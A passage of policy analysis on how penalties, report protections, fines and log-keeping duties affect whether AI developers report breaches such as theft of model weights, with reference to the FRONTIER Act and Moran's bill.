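Protection from enforcement matters most to a company whose report would reveal its own failings. Suppose the developer had protected its weights with a shared password and expected a report to bring $100 million in penalties for poor security, raising the total cost of reporting to $110 million. With the FRONTIER Act's maximum penalty for a year of not reporting, $365 million, the break-even chance of being caught would be 23 per cent. If officials couldn't use the report against the company, the break-even chance would fall to about 3 per cent.

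The drawback is that the threat of those penalties may be what persuades a company to replace the shared password. Moran's bill tries to keep some of that pressure by protecting the report but letting officials use evidence they obtain independently. That seems a reasonable compromise for a first law, though it will make some careless companies harder to punish. The EU could do something similar by promising lower fines to companies that report promptly.

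Larger fines are the most obvious remedy and probably the weakest alone. They have no effect if nobody discovers the concealment, and a young laboratory may not have the money to pay. In Laube and Böhme's model, an audit can't tell concealment from honest ignorance, so a company that fails to notice a breach may also be fined and has a reason to install better detection. AI laws mostly start the reporting clock when a company knows or reasonably believes that a breach has occurred. This is fairer to honest companies but makes ignorance a defence. Larger fines would make that defence more valuable, giving companies more reason not to look for breaches.

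A duty to keep logs would weaken the incentive to conceal a breach. Outside checks of those logs, a few times a year across a handful of companies, would also raise the chance of exposing a quiet theft, which is now close to zero. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of Moran's bill, the Commerce Secretary would have to consider culpability and any good-faith effort to comply when setting a fine. A company that had looked properly and missed a theft could therefore expect leniency, but the bill doesn't require companies to keep logs.
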